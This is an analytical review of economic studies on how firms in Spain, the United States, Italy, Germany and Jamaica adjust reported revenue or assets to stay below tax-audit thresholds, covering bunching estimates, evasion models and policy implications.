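Tax rates and paperwork are the same on both sides of the line. Every firm has to list the value of its dealings with its suppliers and clients, and one computer system compares the lists. Only the follow-up on mismatches differs. The unit that oversees firms above the line has more auditors per firm than the rest of the tax authority, and they are better qualified and more experienced on average. It is still thinly staffed, with 125 senior auditors for about 30,000 firms. Each year they check about 11% of those firms intensively, mostly by sending electronic notices about mismatches. The 2015 working paper gives no comparable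 rate for smaller firms, so it doesn't show how large the gap in audit rates is.

A firm can avoid the unit one year at a time. Each January, it reports its total revenue for the year just ended. If the total is above the threshold, the unit takes on the firm and reviews its returns for that year too. If the total falls below the threshold in a later year, the unit drops the firm and does not review that year's returns. The threshold applies to each legal entity, unless several file together as a tax group, so an owner can also stay below it by splitting a business in two. The Spanish tax agency has documented such splits.

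The data come from the accounts that Spanish firms must file with the Commercial Registry. Firms must report the same figures on their tax returns, and auditors compare the two. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez used 285,570 yearly accounts from 1995 to 2007, all with revenue between €3 million and €9 million. They dropped about 7% of accounts as unreliable, and other firms were missing because they filed late or on paper. The missing firms seem to be less transparent than average, so the sample probably understates how strongly firms respond to the threshold. Including exporters that claim value-added tax (VAT) refunds has the same effect, because the Large Taxpayers' Unit monitors them whatever their size and they have no reason to stay below €6 million. The data do not identify these exporters, so they could not be excluded.

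### How far firms moved

The number of firms in each bin starts to climb at about €5.7 million and drops sharply at the threshold. Above the threshold, there are fewer firms than expected up to about €6.53 million. Over the 13 years, the excess below the threshold came to 3,191 accounts, or about 250 a year.

The estimates changed between versions of the paper. Almunia and López-Rodríguez's 2014 version, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, used data from 1999 onward, and later versions added four earlier years.

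| Version | Data | Average cut in reported revenue | Cut among firms that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 working paper | 1999–2007 | €101,000 (1.7%) | up to €593,000 |
| 2015 working paper | 1995–2007 | €94,000 (1.6%) | €276,000 to €520,000 |
| 2018 article | 1995–2007 | €121,000 (2.0%) | €382,000 to €520,000 |

The average cut is small because it includes firms that stayed above the €6 million threshold. The 2018 figures imply that only about a third of the firms that would have reported revenue just over the threshold moved below it.

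The estimated average response rose by €27,000 between the 2015 and 2018 papers, even though both use the same accounts, the same kind of polynomial and the same window, and the 2015 standard error was only €5,000. The estimate also depends on the window. In the sensitivity checks for the 2018 article, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez got an average of about €107,000 when the window began at €5.8 million and about €145,000 when it began at €5.3 million. Firms clearly cluster just below €6 million, but the estimate of their average response could easily be off by a quarter.

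Theory predicts a spike right at the threshold, but the Spanish cluster is spread over about €300,000 of revenue. One likely reason is that large sales are hard to divide. A firm that needs to lower its revenue by €50,000 may have to leave out or turn down an order worth €200,000. Firms that split into smaller businesses would also end up at various distances from the threshold.

The cluster also seems to have taken time to form. In the 2015 estimates, the average cut grew from €69,000 in 1995, the unit's first year, to €131,000 in 1997. Firms may have been learning about the rule, although the average then fell to €62,000 in 2002 for no obvious reason. Firms rarely stayed in the cluster for more than two or three years, so the bias Marx found in data on charities is probably small here. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez also found, in an earlier draft, that revenue growth slowed markedly as firms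 approached the threshold from below.

### Other rules at similar sizes

Firms clustered just below €6 million in every year of the period. A tax break for small firms, which lowered the rate on profits from 35% to 30%, might have given them another reason to report less revenue. But its revenue limit rose in steps from €1.5 million to €8 million and matched the unit's threshold only in 2004. In every other year, firms did not cluster at the limit for the tax break.

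Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez call it remarkable that firms did not keep their reported revenue below the limits for a large tax cut, but did so to avoid closer monitoring. The contrast is less striking because the lower rate applied only to about the first €90,000 of profit, or €120,000 from 2005, and so saved a firm at most €4,500 to €6,000 a year. Many firms may have found that too little to bother with. The lack of clusters below the tax limits also suggests that a preference for round numbers does not explain the cluster below €6 million, since some of those limits were round numbers too, such as €5 million and €8 million.

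A smaller cluster appears at €4.75 million, where some firms must begin paying for a private audit of their accounts. The audit costs €10,000 to €30,000 a year, but only firms that exceed two of three limits, on revenue, assets and staff, for two years in a row need one. Many firms near €4.75 million could therefore ignore the revenue limit. The cluster is too narrow to affect the estimates at €6 million.

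### Paper trails and auditors

An auditor can only follow up on records that exist. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez express this in their model by multiplying two quantities:

δ = φ × h(u)

Here δ is the chance that the authority detects evasion, and u is the revenue the firm conceals. The function h(u) reflects the records the concealed sales leave behind, and it rises faster and faster as u grows. The authority's monitoring effort, φ, depends on how many auditors it has and how good they are. Crossing the €6 million threshold raises φ but leaves the function h unchanged.

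Suppose the unit doubles φ from 0.2 to 0.4. A wholesaler hides €300,000 of sales to shops, which report their purchases to claim tax credits, so h is 0.5 and the chance of detection rises from 10% to 20%. A restaurant hides the same amount in cash sales to diners, who have no reason to keep receipts, so h is only 0.1 and the chance rises from 2% to 4%. Both chances double, but the wholesaler's rises by ten percentage points and the restaurant's by two, so the wholesaler has a much stronger reason to stay below the line.

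To test this, the researchers divided the firms into 16 sectors and used national statistics to find how much each sector sells to consumers. These are some of the estimates from the 2018 article:

| Sector | Share of sales to consumers | Average cut in reported revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized construction | under 10% | €203,000 |
| Transportation | under 10% | €161,000 |
| Metal manufacturing | under 10% | €154,000 |
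| Equipment manufacturing | under 10% | €127,000 |
| Restaurants and hotels | over 80% | €95,000 |
| Retail | over 80% | €81,000 |

Across all 16 sectors, the average cut is about €7,200 smaller when the share of sales to consumers is ten percentage points higher. Firm size does not seem to explain this, since sectors with more employees or more fixed assets did not respond clearly differently. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that monitoring and traceable records are complements, meaning each makes the other more effective.

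The evidence fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it. It covers only sixteen sectors, and the share of sales to consumers accounts for only 29% of the variation between them. When Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked only at firms with fewer employees than the median, the relationship was weaker and could have been due to chance. Sectors also differ in how easily firms can adjust their reported revenue. A building contractor with a few large clients could delay an invoice from December to January, while a restaurant takes payment every night. This difference alone could produce larger clusters in sectors that sell to other firms. Small Italian firms, which a later section covers, show a contrasting pattern across sectors.

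Even if the model is right, a small cluster does not mean a sector is honest. Restaurants may well hide more of their revenue than metal manufacturers do, but they have less to fear from the unit because its auditors would have few records to check.

### Hidden revenue or lower output

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at firms' spending on materials and wages as a share of reported revenue to tell whether firms were actually taking in less revenue or only reporting less.

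In the model, firms that cut output to get just below the €6 million threshold are slightly more productive than those already there, so they need less material and labor per euro of sales. Their arrival lowers material and labor spending as shares of reported revenue just below the threshold, and both shares jump up above it. If the firms instead keep producing as before and hide some revenue, their spending stays the same while reported revenue shrinks. This raises both shares just below the threshold, and they drop above it.

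Firms can also misreport their costs. Overstating material costs reduces both corporate tax and VAT, and paying some wages in cash avoids payroll tax. Firms that do both have the most to lose from closer monitoring, so they have the strongest reason to keep reported revenue below €6 million.

| What firms below the line do | Materials share when crossing the line | Wage share when crossing the line |
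|---|---|---|
| Cut output | rises | rises |
| Hide revenue only | falls | falls |
| Hide revenue and wages, overstate materials | falls | rises |
| **Observed** | **falls from almost 80% to 78%** | **rises from about 10% to 11%** |

Only one of the three explanations fits both changes. If firms reported honestly and stayed below the threshold only by actually reducing their sales, the materials share would not fall.

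The share of the cluster that comes from misreporting is harder to determine. The unit supervises firms above the threshold, which may stop them from overstating materials or hiding wages. If so, the materials share could fall at the threshold and the wage share could rise even if many firms in the cluster had really cut their output. The test is therefore better evidence that smaller firms misreport their costs than that firms in the cluster hid sales to get there.

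The mix of firms could also affect the shares. If firms that spend a lot on materials and little on labor were more likely to move below the threshold, the shares would shift in the observed directions even if those firms misreported nothing. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez reject this explanation because sectors with more employees did not have smaller clusters. But the number of employees is only a rough guide to how much of its revenue a firm spends on wages.

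The incentive to hide wages is also weaker than the payroll tax rate alone implies. In the years studied, payroll tax came to €38 on every €100 of wages, of which the employer paid €31. A firm that hid €100 of wages saved the €38 but could no longer deduct the wages or its own contribution from taxable profit. At the 35% corporate rate, the lost deduction cost it about €46. A firm that owed corporate tax would therefore gain from hiding wages only if doing so brought other savings. The model assumes such savings exist, because Spanish labor rules make official employment costly. Low official pay also gives a firm more room to cut total pay in a bad year. Firms that owe no corporate tax would gain from the payroll saving alone.

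### The gap in reported profit

Firms below the line report taxable profits averaging about 5% of revenue, and firms above it report about 6%. The average jumps right at the line and is nearly flat on either side, even far from it. Reported value added, which approximates the amount subject to VAT, also jumps there, from about 19% of revenue to 22%. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found similar jumps in profit and value added when they looked at five broad sectors separately.

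Firms above the threshold report higher average profit than firms below it, and the simplest explanation is that firms report more of their profit when the unit is watching. Near the threshold, the difference could also reflect which firms moved. If the firms with the most to hide moved below the threshold, they would lower average reported profit there and leave more honest firms above. That can't explain a difference between firms with €4 million in revenue and firms with €8 million, because firms that moved lowered their reported revenue by about half a million euros at most.

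This gap matters more than the cluster because it involves far more money. About 250 firms a year join the cluster. If each hides €300,000, as Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez assume, the total is €75 million a year. In a typical year, about 11,000 of the accounts show revenue between €3 million and €4.25 million, and around four fifths of firms have taxable profits. If supervision raised the reported profit of the firms in that range with taxable profits by 1% of revenue, they would declare at least €260 million more each year. That figure excludes firms with revenue below €3 million or between €4.25 million and €6 million.

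The profit figures suggest that the unit improves compliance among the firms it monitors, which far outnumber those clustered just below €6 million. Looking only at the cluster could make the policy seem like a failure.

The registry data begin in the year the unit opened, so nobody can check whether the step existed before then. The profit figures also exclude firms that owed no corporate tax. Still, it is hard to think of another reason for reported profits to jump at €6 million in revenue, since in most years no tax rate changes there.

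### Would more monitoring pay?

The 2018 article concludes that extending stricter monitoring to smaller firms would bring "substantial welfare gains." Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez reach a similar conclusion in their 2015 working paper. The gain comes from resources that firms would no longer waste on evasion, for example by keeping a second set of books or turning away customers who want to pay by card. They do not count the extra tax as a gain, because it only moves money from firms to the government.

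To estimate this waste, they looked at firms that stay just above the line. Based on the one-point gap, such a firm reports about €60,000 more profit than it would below the line and pays about €19,500 more tax. It could avoid the extra tax by reporting slightly less revenue. Since it doesn't, they infer that avoiding the unit would cost it at least €19,500, or roughly 6% of its average profit of €330,000. They apply about the same percentage to the €60,000 of profit that the firm no longer hides and get a saving of €3,300 a year for each firm added to the unit. Including payroll tax and VAT raises their most optimistic estimate to €57,000. Monitoring another firm would cost only €250 to €333 in auditors' pay.

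Even the low estimate is about ten times the cost, but it depends on some strong assumptions. The €19,500 is an estimate of what it would cost a firm to get below the threshold, and may be a poor guide to the cost of the evasion that monitoring prevents. Some firms may also stay above the threshold because they know little about the unit, which the researchers acknowledge would make their estimate too high. They also assume that monitoring does not reduce output.

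The calculation also leaves out what firms spend on dealing with auditors, though including it may not change the conclusion. The unit checks about 11% of its firms each year, so each check would have to cost a firm about €30,000 to cancel out an average saving of €3,300. Most checks begin with an electronic notice and probably cost much less.

Lowering the threshold for everyone is also different from adding one firm to the unit. If Spain lowered it to €4 million, a new cluster would form just below it, probably a larger one because there are more firms of that size. The researchers estimate that evasion by firms in the existing cluster wastes between €4.4 million and €14.3 million a year. The unit costs the authority an extra €7.5 million to €10 million a year.

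## United States: corporations just under $10 million in assets

DeBacker and colleagues combined every US corporate tax return from 2000 to 2010 with the audit records. Unlike researchers studying Spain, they could compare audit rates on both sides of the cutoff and look at the years before it existed. This let them check whether clustering just below $10 million in assets rose and fell with the difference in audit rates. It mostly did, although a few years fit badly. The firms in the cluster showed no sign of unusually aggressive tax planning.

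### Three rules at the same line

Most firms near the $10 million cutoff are private companies. C corporations with $7 million to $13 million in assets take in $19 million a year on average and report about $770,000 of net income. A C corporation pays tax on its own profits, while an S corporation passes its profits on to its shareholders, who pay the tax.

The IRS created a division for large and mid-size businesses in 2000, with more staff per taxpayer than the division for small firms. It covered businesses with at least $5 million in assets until 2002, when the IRS raised the threshold to $10 million. C corporations above the same threshold also had to file Schedule M-3 starting in tax year 2004, and S corporations had to file it from 2006. The form lists the differences between the profit in a firm's financial statements and the taxable income on its return. The Treasury suspected that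 large differences were a sign of tax shelters.

The third change, which also began in tax year 2004, was a jump in the audit rate for C corporations at $10 million in assets. S corporations had no such jump, and the IRS audited fewer than 5% of them on either side of the threshold.

IRS staff who spoke to DeBacker and colleagues weren't sure why the audit rate had jumped, but other sources suggest an explanation. In *Analysis of Ten-Year Trends in Large Business Examination Results*, Macias and Wang describe a drive in fiscal year 2004 to finish large-business audits faster, which freed staff to audit more firms. TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University, argues in its 2008 report *Audits of Largest Corporations Slide to All Time Low* that the IRS's large-business division raised its audit count by turning to corporations with $10 million to $50 million in assets, which take less time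 to audit. These were the smallest corporations the division handled. The jump at $10 million may therefore be a side effect of where the IRS had set the boundary between its divisions.

### Clustering year by year

The table shows the results for C corporations. A bunching estimate near zero means that there was no cluster.

| Tax year | Audit-rate gap (percentage points) | Bunching estimate | Standard error |
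|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.6 | −0.007 | 0.122 |
| 2001 | 6.0 | −0.029 | 0.151 |
| 2002 | 5.4 | −0.099 | 0.156 |
| 2003 | 9.7 | −0.090 | 0.140 |
| 2004 | 17.0 | 0.461 | 0.151 |
| 2005 | 10.6 | 0.559 | 0.136 |
| 2006 | 6.9 | 0.263 | 0.139 |
| 2007 | 13.1 | 0.348 | 0.130 |
| 2008 | 14.4 | 0.401 | 0.155 |
| 2009 | 4.0 | 0.168 | 0.156 |
| 2010 | 5.1 | 0.068 | 0.155 |

The division's boundary moved from $5 million to $10 million in 2002, but firms did not visibly cluster below the new boundary until 2004. They had not clustered below the old one, where the audit rate did not jump. For 2004 and 2005 together, the bunching estimate is 0.509, which DeBacker and colleagues interpret as an average cut of about $0.5 million, or 5% of assets. The cluster faded after 2008, when the audit-rate gap fell to four or five percentage points.

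The form hardly changed between 2004 and 2010, so it can't easily explain why the cluster shrank. Over those seven years, the correlation between the audit-rate gap and the bunching estimate is about 0.77. DeBacker and colleagues divide the 5% response in 2004–2005 by that period's gap of 13.7 points to get an elasticity of 0.37, meaning firms cut their reported assets by 0.37% for each percentage point of the gap. A straight line through all eleven years in the table has almost the same slope.

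The evidence that the cluster disappeared is weaker than the evidence that it formed. The drop between 2008 and 2009 is only about as large as its standard error. When DeBacker and colleagues pooled 2010 with 2011, the estimate was 0.277, with a standard error of 0.128, although the gap was only 4.4 points. The estimate for 2010 alone is close to zero, so firms probably clustered again in 2011.

The dollar figure may also be too high. The cluster lies between $9.7 million and $10 million, a range that would normally hold about 1,200 firms over two years. An average cut of $0.5 million would add about 2,000 firms, bringing the total to nearly three times the usual number. Researchers often express bunching estimates in bins instead of dollars. If 0.509 means about half of a $50,000 bin, the average cut was about $25,000, or 0.25% of assets, and the elasticity would be proportionally smaller.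 The timing of the cluster doesn't depend on which unit is correct.

### The audits or the form

If C corporations were staying below $10 million to avoid the form, S corporations should have clustered there too once they had to file it. The bunching estimate for S corporations was 0.103 (standard error 0.079) in 2006–2007, their first two years with the form, and 0.043 in 2010–2011. DeBacker and colleagues conclude that C corporations were mainly avoiding audits.

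The 2008–2009 estimates don't fit as well. The estimate for S corporations was 0.276, almost the same as the 0.278 for C corporations, even though the audit-rate gap was 1.4 percentage points for S corporations and 9.2 for C corporations. With an elasticity of 0.37, a 1.4-point gap should have produced a response about a fifth as large as the one observed. The S corporation estimate could be due to chance, since fewer than half as many S corporations as C corporations have assets near $10 million.

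The absence of a cluster in 2002–2003 is also hard to explain, because the gap in audit rates averaged 7.5 percentage points in those years and reached 9.7 in 2003, more than in 2006, when there was some sign of clustering. Firms may not have known about the gap yet. Each March, the IRS publishes the previous fiscal year's audit rates by size of corporation, with $10 million as one of the boundaries. TRAC's *IRS Face-to-Face Audits of Federal Income Tax Returns Filed by Corporations* (2009) lists a fiscal 2003 rate of 3.3% for corporations with $5 million to $10 million in assets and 5.9% for those with $10 million to $50 million. By fiscal 2007 the rates were 2.9% and 14.7%.

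But slow learning makes the 2004 cluster harder to explain. The fiscal 2004 audit rates, the first to show a wide gap, came out in March 2005, so a firm closing its books in December 2004 could have looked up only the earlier gap of less than three percentage points. Some accountants may have noticed the change sooner through their clients. The form was much harder to miss, since every C corporation above the $10 million line had to file it.

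The form and the audits may have mattered together. The form shows an auditor where a firm's two profit figures differ, which could make an audit more costly for the firm. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez make a similar point about Spain, where monitoring works better when there are records to check. The American results fit this idea fairly well:

| | No form | Form required |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit-rate gap of 6 points or less** | No cluster (C corporations 2000–2002, S corporations 2000–2005) | No clear cluster for C corporations in 2009 or 2010; S corporations clustered only in 2008–2009 |
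| **Audit-rate gap above 6 points** | No cluster (C corporations 2003) | Cluster (C corporations 2004–2008) |

Only 2003 had a large gap in audit rates without the form, so there is too little data to tell whether the audits alone would have caused the cluster. There is stronger evidence that the form alone did not cause it.

### Why an ordinary firm might avoid an audit

Firms might stay below $10 million in assets to claim doubtful deductions with less risk. If so, they should pay less tax relative to their income than firms above the threshold. DeBacker and colleagues therefore compared effective tax rates, the tax paid as a share of income before deductions such as interest and depreciation. The rates did not jump at $10 million in 2002–2003 or in 2004–2005.

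This is evidence against unusually aggressive deductions, but it doesn't rule out every kind of evasion. A firm that leaves a sale off its return lowers both its tax and its reported income, so its effective tax rate may hardly change. The averages also combine firms that moved below the $10 million threshold with firms that would have been there anyway, which could hide a modest difference. Still, these records don't justify treating reported assets of $9.9 million as a sign of cheating.

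DeBacker and colleagues also estimated what an audit costs a typical firm near the line. An IRS agent spends about 67 hours auditing a corporation of this size. They assume that the firm spends as much time on the audit as the agent does, at $100 an hour, which comes to $6,700. The average audit also adds about $50,000 to the firm's tax bill. With an audit-rate gap of about ten percentage points, the expected cost of crossing the line is

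0.10 × ($6,700 + $50,000) = $5,670 a year.

Most of this is extra tax, so the figure describes a firm with an average amount for auditors to correct. The correction may come from an honest mistake or a disputed reading of the law. A firm with a perfect return would save only $670 in staff time. Audits that lead to no change in tax are common. TRAC found that they took up about a third of the hours auditors spent on corporations with $5 million to $50 million in assets in fiscal 2007.

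The saving for a firm with a perfect return is probably larger than $670, because audits above the line also take longer. TRAC reports an average of 65 hours for corporations with $5 million to $10 million in assets and 169 hours for those with $10 million to $50 million. DeBacker and colleagues report average audit rates of 6% just below the line and 15% just above it. By these figures, crossing the line would raise the expected audit time from about 4 hours a year to 25 and add about $2,100 in costs. This estimate is somewhat too high for a firm right at the line, because the 169-hour average includes much larger companies.

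Even $5,670 is a weak reason to shrink a business. The average firm near the line earns roughly 8% on its assets, so giving up $500,000 of typical assets would cost it about $40,000 a year. Firms in the cluster presumably had cheaper ways to get below the line. For example, a firm with $10.1 million in assets and some spare cash could repay part of a bank loan in December. That would reduce its assets and debts by the same amount, and its books would still be correct.

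### Smaller firms or smaller reports

DeBacker and colleagues think that firms in the cluster probably did hold fewer assets. A firm that used assets it hadn't reported would seem to earn an unusually high return on those it had. They found no sign of this, but they call the evidence only suggestive. If a firm hid 5% of its assets, a true return of 8% would look like 8.4%, a difference that would be easy to miss.

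Firms just below $10 million in assets also became more likely to stay there. After 2004, 5.8% of C corporations within $150,000 below the threshold were in the same range a year later, compared with 3.8% of those in the range just above it. The two rates differed little before 2004.

Evidence that the $10 million threshold slowed growth is weaker. DeBacker and colleagues followed corporations that had between $8 million and $12 million in assets in 2003 and measured how much more C corporations grew than S corporations after that year. This difference was about $980,000 smaller among firms that started below $10 million than among firms that started above it. They interpret this as a sign that the new rules slowed the growth of smaller C corporations.

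But the same estimates imply that smaller C corporations gained about $0.9 million more in assets than smaller S corporations, while larger C corporations gained about $1.9 million more than larger S corporations. The result could therefore reflect fast growth among the larger C corporations instead of slow growth among the smaller ones. The difference also kept widening until 2010, after the audit-rate gap had narrowed.

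Size thresholds can hold back growth in other settings. In *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026) studied the abolition of a size-based payroll tax rule. They estimate that the rule had reduced the number of firms above its threshold by 18% and lowered employment, capital and value added at affected firms by 10%. Standard before-and-after comparisons of firms showed almost no effect. But that threshold changed the tax itself, so its effects may be a poor guide to the effects of an audit threshold.

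### Thresholds without a cluster

In April 2009, Jamaica opened a large taxpayer office for firms with yearly receipts of at least J$500 million, or about US$5.7 million. *Corporate profitability and effective tax rate* (Tennant and Tracey, 2019) found that the office raised firms' reported profit margins by two to three percentage points. Firms seem to have had a reason to avoid the office, yet they did not cluster below the threshold. DeBacker and colleagues suggest that differences in audit rates could explain why Spanish firms clustered and Jamaican firms did not, but neither study measured those differences.

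*The Effect of Taxpayer Service Provision on Tax Compliance for Large Taxpayers* (Small, 2017) also found no cluster at the Jamaican threshold and offers another explanation. The office also takes on firms that pay at least J$50 million in tax or are related to an existing client, so a firm can't be sure of avoiding it by reporting lower receipts. Some firms may want to join, since the office gives each client a personal contact who provides tax advice and helps with paperwork. A slight cluster could also have gone unnoticed, because Small had only 2,432 corporate tax returns with receipts between J$100 million and J$1 billion, while DeBacker and colleagues had almost 130,000 near the American threshold.

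Klimsa and Ullmann (2023), in *Threshold-dependent tax enforcement and the size distribution of firms*, found no clustering of German firms at the thresholds between size classes. They studied nearly all German firms, about 2.7 million, so too little data can't explain the result. In 2010, the tax authorities audited 21% of firms in the largest class and 7% in the next one down, a gap about as wide as the American one in 2004–2005.

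The German thresholds are harder to aim for. They differ by industry, and a firm moves up a class if either its revenue or its profit is too high. The government also changes them every three years and applies the new ones to figures from two or three years earlier, so a firm can't know exactly which thresholds will apply when it closes its books. Klimsa and Ullmann think that the cost of tracking these rules and adjusting to them outweighs the benefit of avoiding an audit. But the thresholds had never fallen, so a firm could have safely aimed below the current ones, and there is no sign that many did.

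## Italy: small firms told the revenue figure that avoids an audit

German firms couldn't be sure which size thresholds would apply when they closed their books, but for two decades Italy told its smallest businesses their cutoff before they filed. A free computer program showed each business the revenue that the tax authority expected, and a business that reported at least that much was safe from one kind of audit. Huge numbers of businesses reported almost exactly the expected amount. Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, argue that businesses still declared more income than they would have under a secret rule. The clustering is very clear, but their argument depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

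### The Sector Studies

The Sector Studies (*Studi di Settore*) started in 1998 and covered businesses and self-employed people with up to €5.2 million in yearly revenue. Most were far smaller than the Spanish and American firms near those countries' thresholds. The median filer reported about €65,000, and individuals submitted almost two thirds of the files.

1. For each sector, a public company called SOSE fitted a linear model to past returns. The model predicted a business's revenue from its operating costs, staff, equipment, and the size and location of its premises. SOSE updated each model at least every three years.
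2. Between February and May, after the business year had ended, the tax authority released a program called Gerico that contained the models.
3. A business typed in its details, and Gerico displayed its predicted revenue.
4. The business filed in June or September. By then it knew the figure and could still change its report. It could even add revenue on the form, beyond what its books showed, to reach the figure.
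5. If it reported less than the figure, the authority could open an assessment for that reason alone. If it reported the figure or more, the authority lost that ground for an audit but could still audit it for other reasons.

Suppose the model for hairdressers predicts revenue of €24,000 plus €1.20 for every euro of costs. A salon with costs of €30,000 gets a figure of €60,000. If it took in €80,000 and planned to declare €50,000, it knows that declaring another €10,000 would keep it from being flagged. It can't cancel the extra tax by inventing €10,000 of costs, because its figure would then rise to €72,000. Di Gregorio and Paradisi pointed out this advantage in their 2022 version of the study. But the salon can instead leave out €10,000 of its real costs, which lowers its figure to €48,000 and lets it declare €50,000 as planned.

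This design is closer to the theory of audit cutoffs than a size threshold is, because it flags low reports and sets a higher cutoff for businesses that probably earn more. *Using Prediction Models to Design Tax Enforcement*, by Paradisi and Sartori, finds that such predictions are useful mainly because they encourage people to declare income, and that better targeting of audits adds very little. In their model, an authority with precise enough predictions could collect almost all the tax due. But SOSE fitted the Italian models to what businesses had declared, so if a whole trade hid revenue, the revenue figures for that trade were probably too low.

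### Who raises and who lowers a report

In the model that Di Gregorio and colleagues use, a firm chooses what to declare so as to keep as much money as possible:

V = y − τd − τγp(d)(y − d) − c(y − d)

Here y is the firm's true revenue, d is what it declares, τ is the tax rate, and p(d) is the chance of an audit at that declaration. An audited evader pays γ euros for every euro of missing tax. The function c is the cost of hiding money, which rises faster as the firm hides more. The tax in the model is on revenue, although Italy mostly taxes profit.

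A firm gains τ(1 − γp) on average by hiding one more euro, and it stops when the cost of hiding another euro reaches that amount. If every firm faces the same chance of an audit, large and small firms therefore hide the same sum, except for firms that earn less than that sum and declare nothing.

In this example, the tax rate is 30%, an evader who is audited pays double the missing tax, and hiding e thousand euros costs 0.006e² thousand euros. Gerico's figure is €60,000, and the chance of an audit is 14% below it and 5% at or above it. Every firm hides something, because full reporting would be the best choice only if the chance of an audit were at least 50%. The second column of the table shows how firms divide into four groups, and the third shows what happens when the authority widens the gap to 20% below the figure and 0% at or above it.

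| Group | 14% below the line, 5% above | 20% below the line, 0% above |
|---|---|---|
| Declares nothing | earns under €18,000 | earns under €15,000 |
| Evades at the high audit rate | earns €18,000–69,000, hides €18,000 | earns €15,000–65,000, hides €15,000 |
| Declares exactly €60,000 | earns €69,000–82,500 | earns €65,000–85,000 |
| Evades at the low audit rate | earns over €82,500, hides €22,500 | earns over €85,000, hides €25,000 |

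A firm that earns €69,000 is indifferent between hiding €18,000 with a 14% chance of an audit and declaring €60,000, which hides only €9,000, with a 5% chance. Firms that earn a little less could declare €60,000 without overstating what they earned, but they prefer to declare less and accept the 14% chance.

When the gap widens, most firms on the flagged side declare €3,000 more. A firm that earns €67,000 raises its declaration from €49,000 to €60,000. But the highest earners declare €2,500 less, because they now face no audit risk. Some firms that used to declare between €60,000 and €62,500 now declare exactly €60,000, so firms move to the cutoff from above as well as below.

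For a small widening of the gap, the change in average declared revenue is

f(ŷ + ẽ) × (e_H − ẽ) × (fall in ẽ) + M_H × (fall in e_H) − M_L × (rise in e_L)

ŷ is the line, and e_H and e_L are the amounts that firms hide at the high and low audit rates. The firm with the lowest true revenue at the line hides ẽ, which is €9,000 in the second column, and f is the density of firms at that true revenue. M_H and M_L are the shares of firms that evade at each rate. The first term is the gain from firms that jump to the line, the second is the gain from firms that stay below it, and the third is the loss from firms above it.

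An audit cutoff can raise or lower the total revenue that firms hide. If true revenues are spread evenly from zero to €120,000, firms hide €17,800 on average under the 14% and 5% rule, compared with €18,260 if the authority spread the same number of audits evenly over all firms. But if the authority starts from a 10% audit rate for all firms and stops auditing those above the cutoff, average hidden revenue rises from €18,330 to €19,480, while the number of audits falls by about 40%.

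### The cluster at the predicted figure

Di Gregorio and colleagues used about 26.7 million files from 4.7 million businesses. They had every file from 2007 to 2010, plus later files, up to 2016, for businesses that had filed every year from 2008 to 2010. They calculated the percentage gap between each file's reported and predicted revenue and sorted the files into bins one percentage point wide. The first bin on the unflagged side had an excess of files equal to 9.56 times the number predicted by the fitted curve (standard error 0.61). The average response was €7,034, or about 11% of the median filer's revenue. Most other choices of window and polynomial gave larger estimates.

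Each business had its own threshold, which rules out some of the usual alternative explanations for bunching. A preference for round numbers can't explain the spike because few of the thresholds were round. Nor can an industry whose revenues happen to fall near one particular amount. Reported revenues would cluster loosely around the thresholds even without an audit rule, because the model is designed to predict revenue, but no prediction is accurate enough to put so many businesses within 1% of their thresholds.

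A business in the spike may have raised its reported revenue, or, like the salon that leaves out some of its costs, it may have lowered the figure by changing the details it typed into Gerico. The histogram shows only the distance between reported revenue and the figure, so it looks the same in both cases.

The clustering was stronger in provinces with more tax evasion. Di Gregorio and colleagues compared Italy's 110 provinces on nine measures of evasion and three indexes that combine them. The measures include unpaid television fees, unregistered buildings found in aerial photographs, estimated gaps in several taxes, and some 620,000 anonymous reports to a website where customers complain of missing receipts. All nine measures and all three indexes correlated positively with clustering, most of them clearly. A province one standard deviation higher on an index of the official measures had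 clustering about half a standard deviation higher. Clustering was also stronger where more businesses declared no revenue, as the model predicts. The model also predicts more clustering where local tax rates are higher, but that correlation, though positive, could be due to chance.

These comparisons control for wealth and region, but because they are between places, they don't show that the businesses in the cluster were the ones evading tax.

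Businesses that sold to consumers clustered more than those that sold to other firms. The clustering estimate averaged about 9, and it was about 5 higher in a sector that sold only to consumers than in one that sold nothing to them. In Spain, consumer-facing sectors clustered less, probably because better auditors are a threat mainly when they have invoices to check. In Italy, a low report was itself grounds for an assessment, so a café that took cash faced as much risk as a wholesaler. The café also had more hidden revenue, some of which it could declare to reach its figure exactly.

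Businesses seem to have responded almost entirely by changing the revenue they reported, not the work they did. They learned the figure months after the year had ended, when it was too late to turn away a customer or take on more work. A formula could stay the same for three years, but clustering was no higher in the third year than in the first. It should have grown if businesses had been learning to predict the figure and adjusting their work during the year.

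A firm can change its reported revenue to avoid an audit without evading tax. A shop that earned €55,000, for example, might have reported €60,000 and paid tax on the extra €5,000 to avoid a dispute. The model leaves this out because it assumes that audits always reveal a firm's true revenue and cost an honest firm nothing. Di Gregorio and Paradisi cite earlier research that found over-reporting to be rare in Italy.

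### The reward regime

From 2011, the government gave businesses a stronger reason to report the revenue predicted for them. Until then, those that complied had only limited protection from audits that reconstruct revenue from indirect evidence, such as the usual markup in a trade. The protection covered undeclared amounts of up to €50,000 and 40% of revenue. The reward regime (*regime premiale*) removed that limit, restricted another type of audit that estimates a taxpayer's income, and gave the tax authority one year less to open a case. To qualify, a business had to report at least its predicted revenue and keep several accounting indicators within the normal range for its sector. The government encouraged closer scrutiny of businesses that did not qualify.

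The tax authority extended the regime to 54 sectors in 2011 and to 155 of the 193 sectors by 2015, so Di Gregorio and colleagues could compare sectors that had joined with those that had not. They grouped businesses by how far the revenue they reported in the year before their sector joined was from the figure that avoids an audit. After the sector joined, more businesses from every group reported revenue at their figure or just above it. Even those that had been more than 10% above their figure moved closer to it.

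Some of this movement would probably have happened anyway. A business that reports revenue unusually far from its predicted figure one year will tend to be closer the next, and the most common amount to report is the figure itself. Because the groups are based on a single year's reports, the comparison between sectors may not remove this effect. A business that had reported more than its predicted figure could also have moved closer without cutting its reported revenue, if the figure rose.

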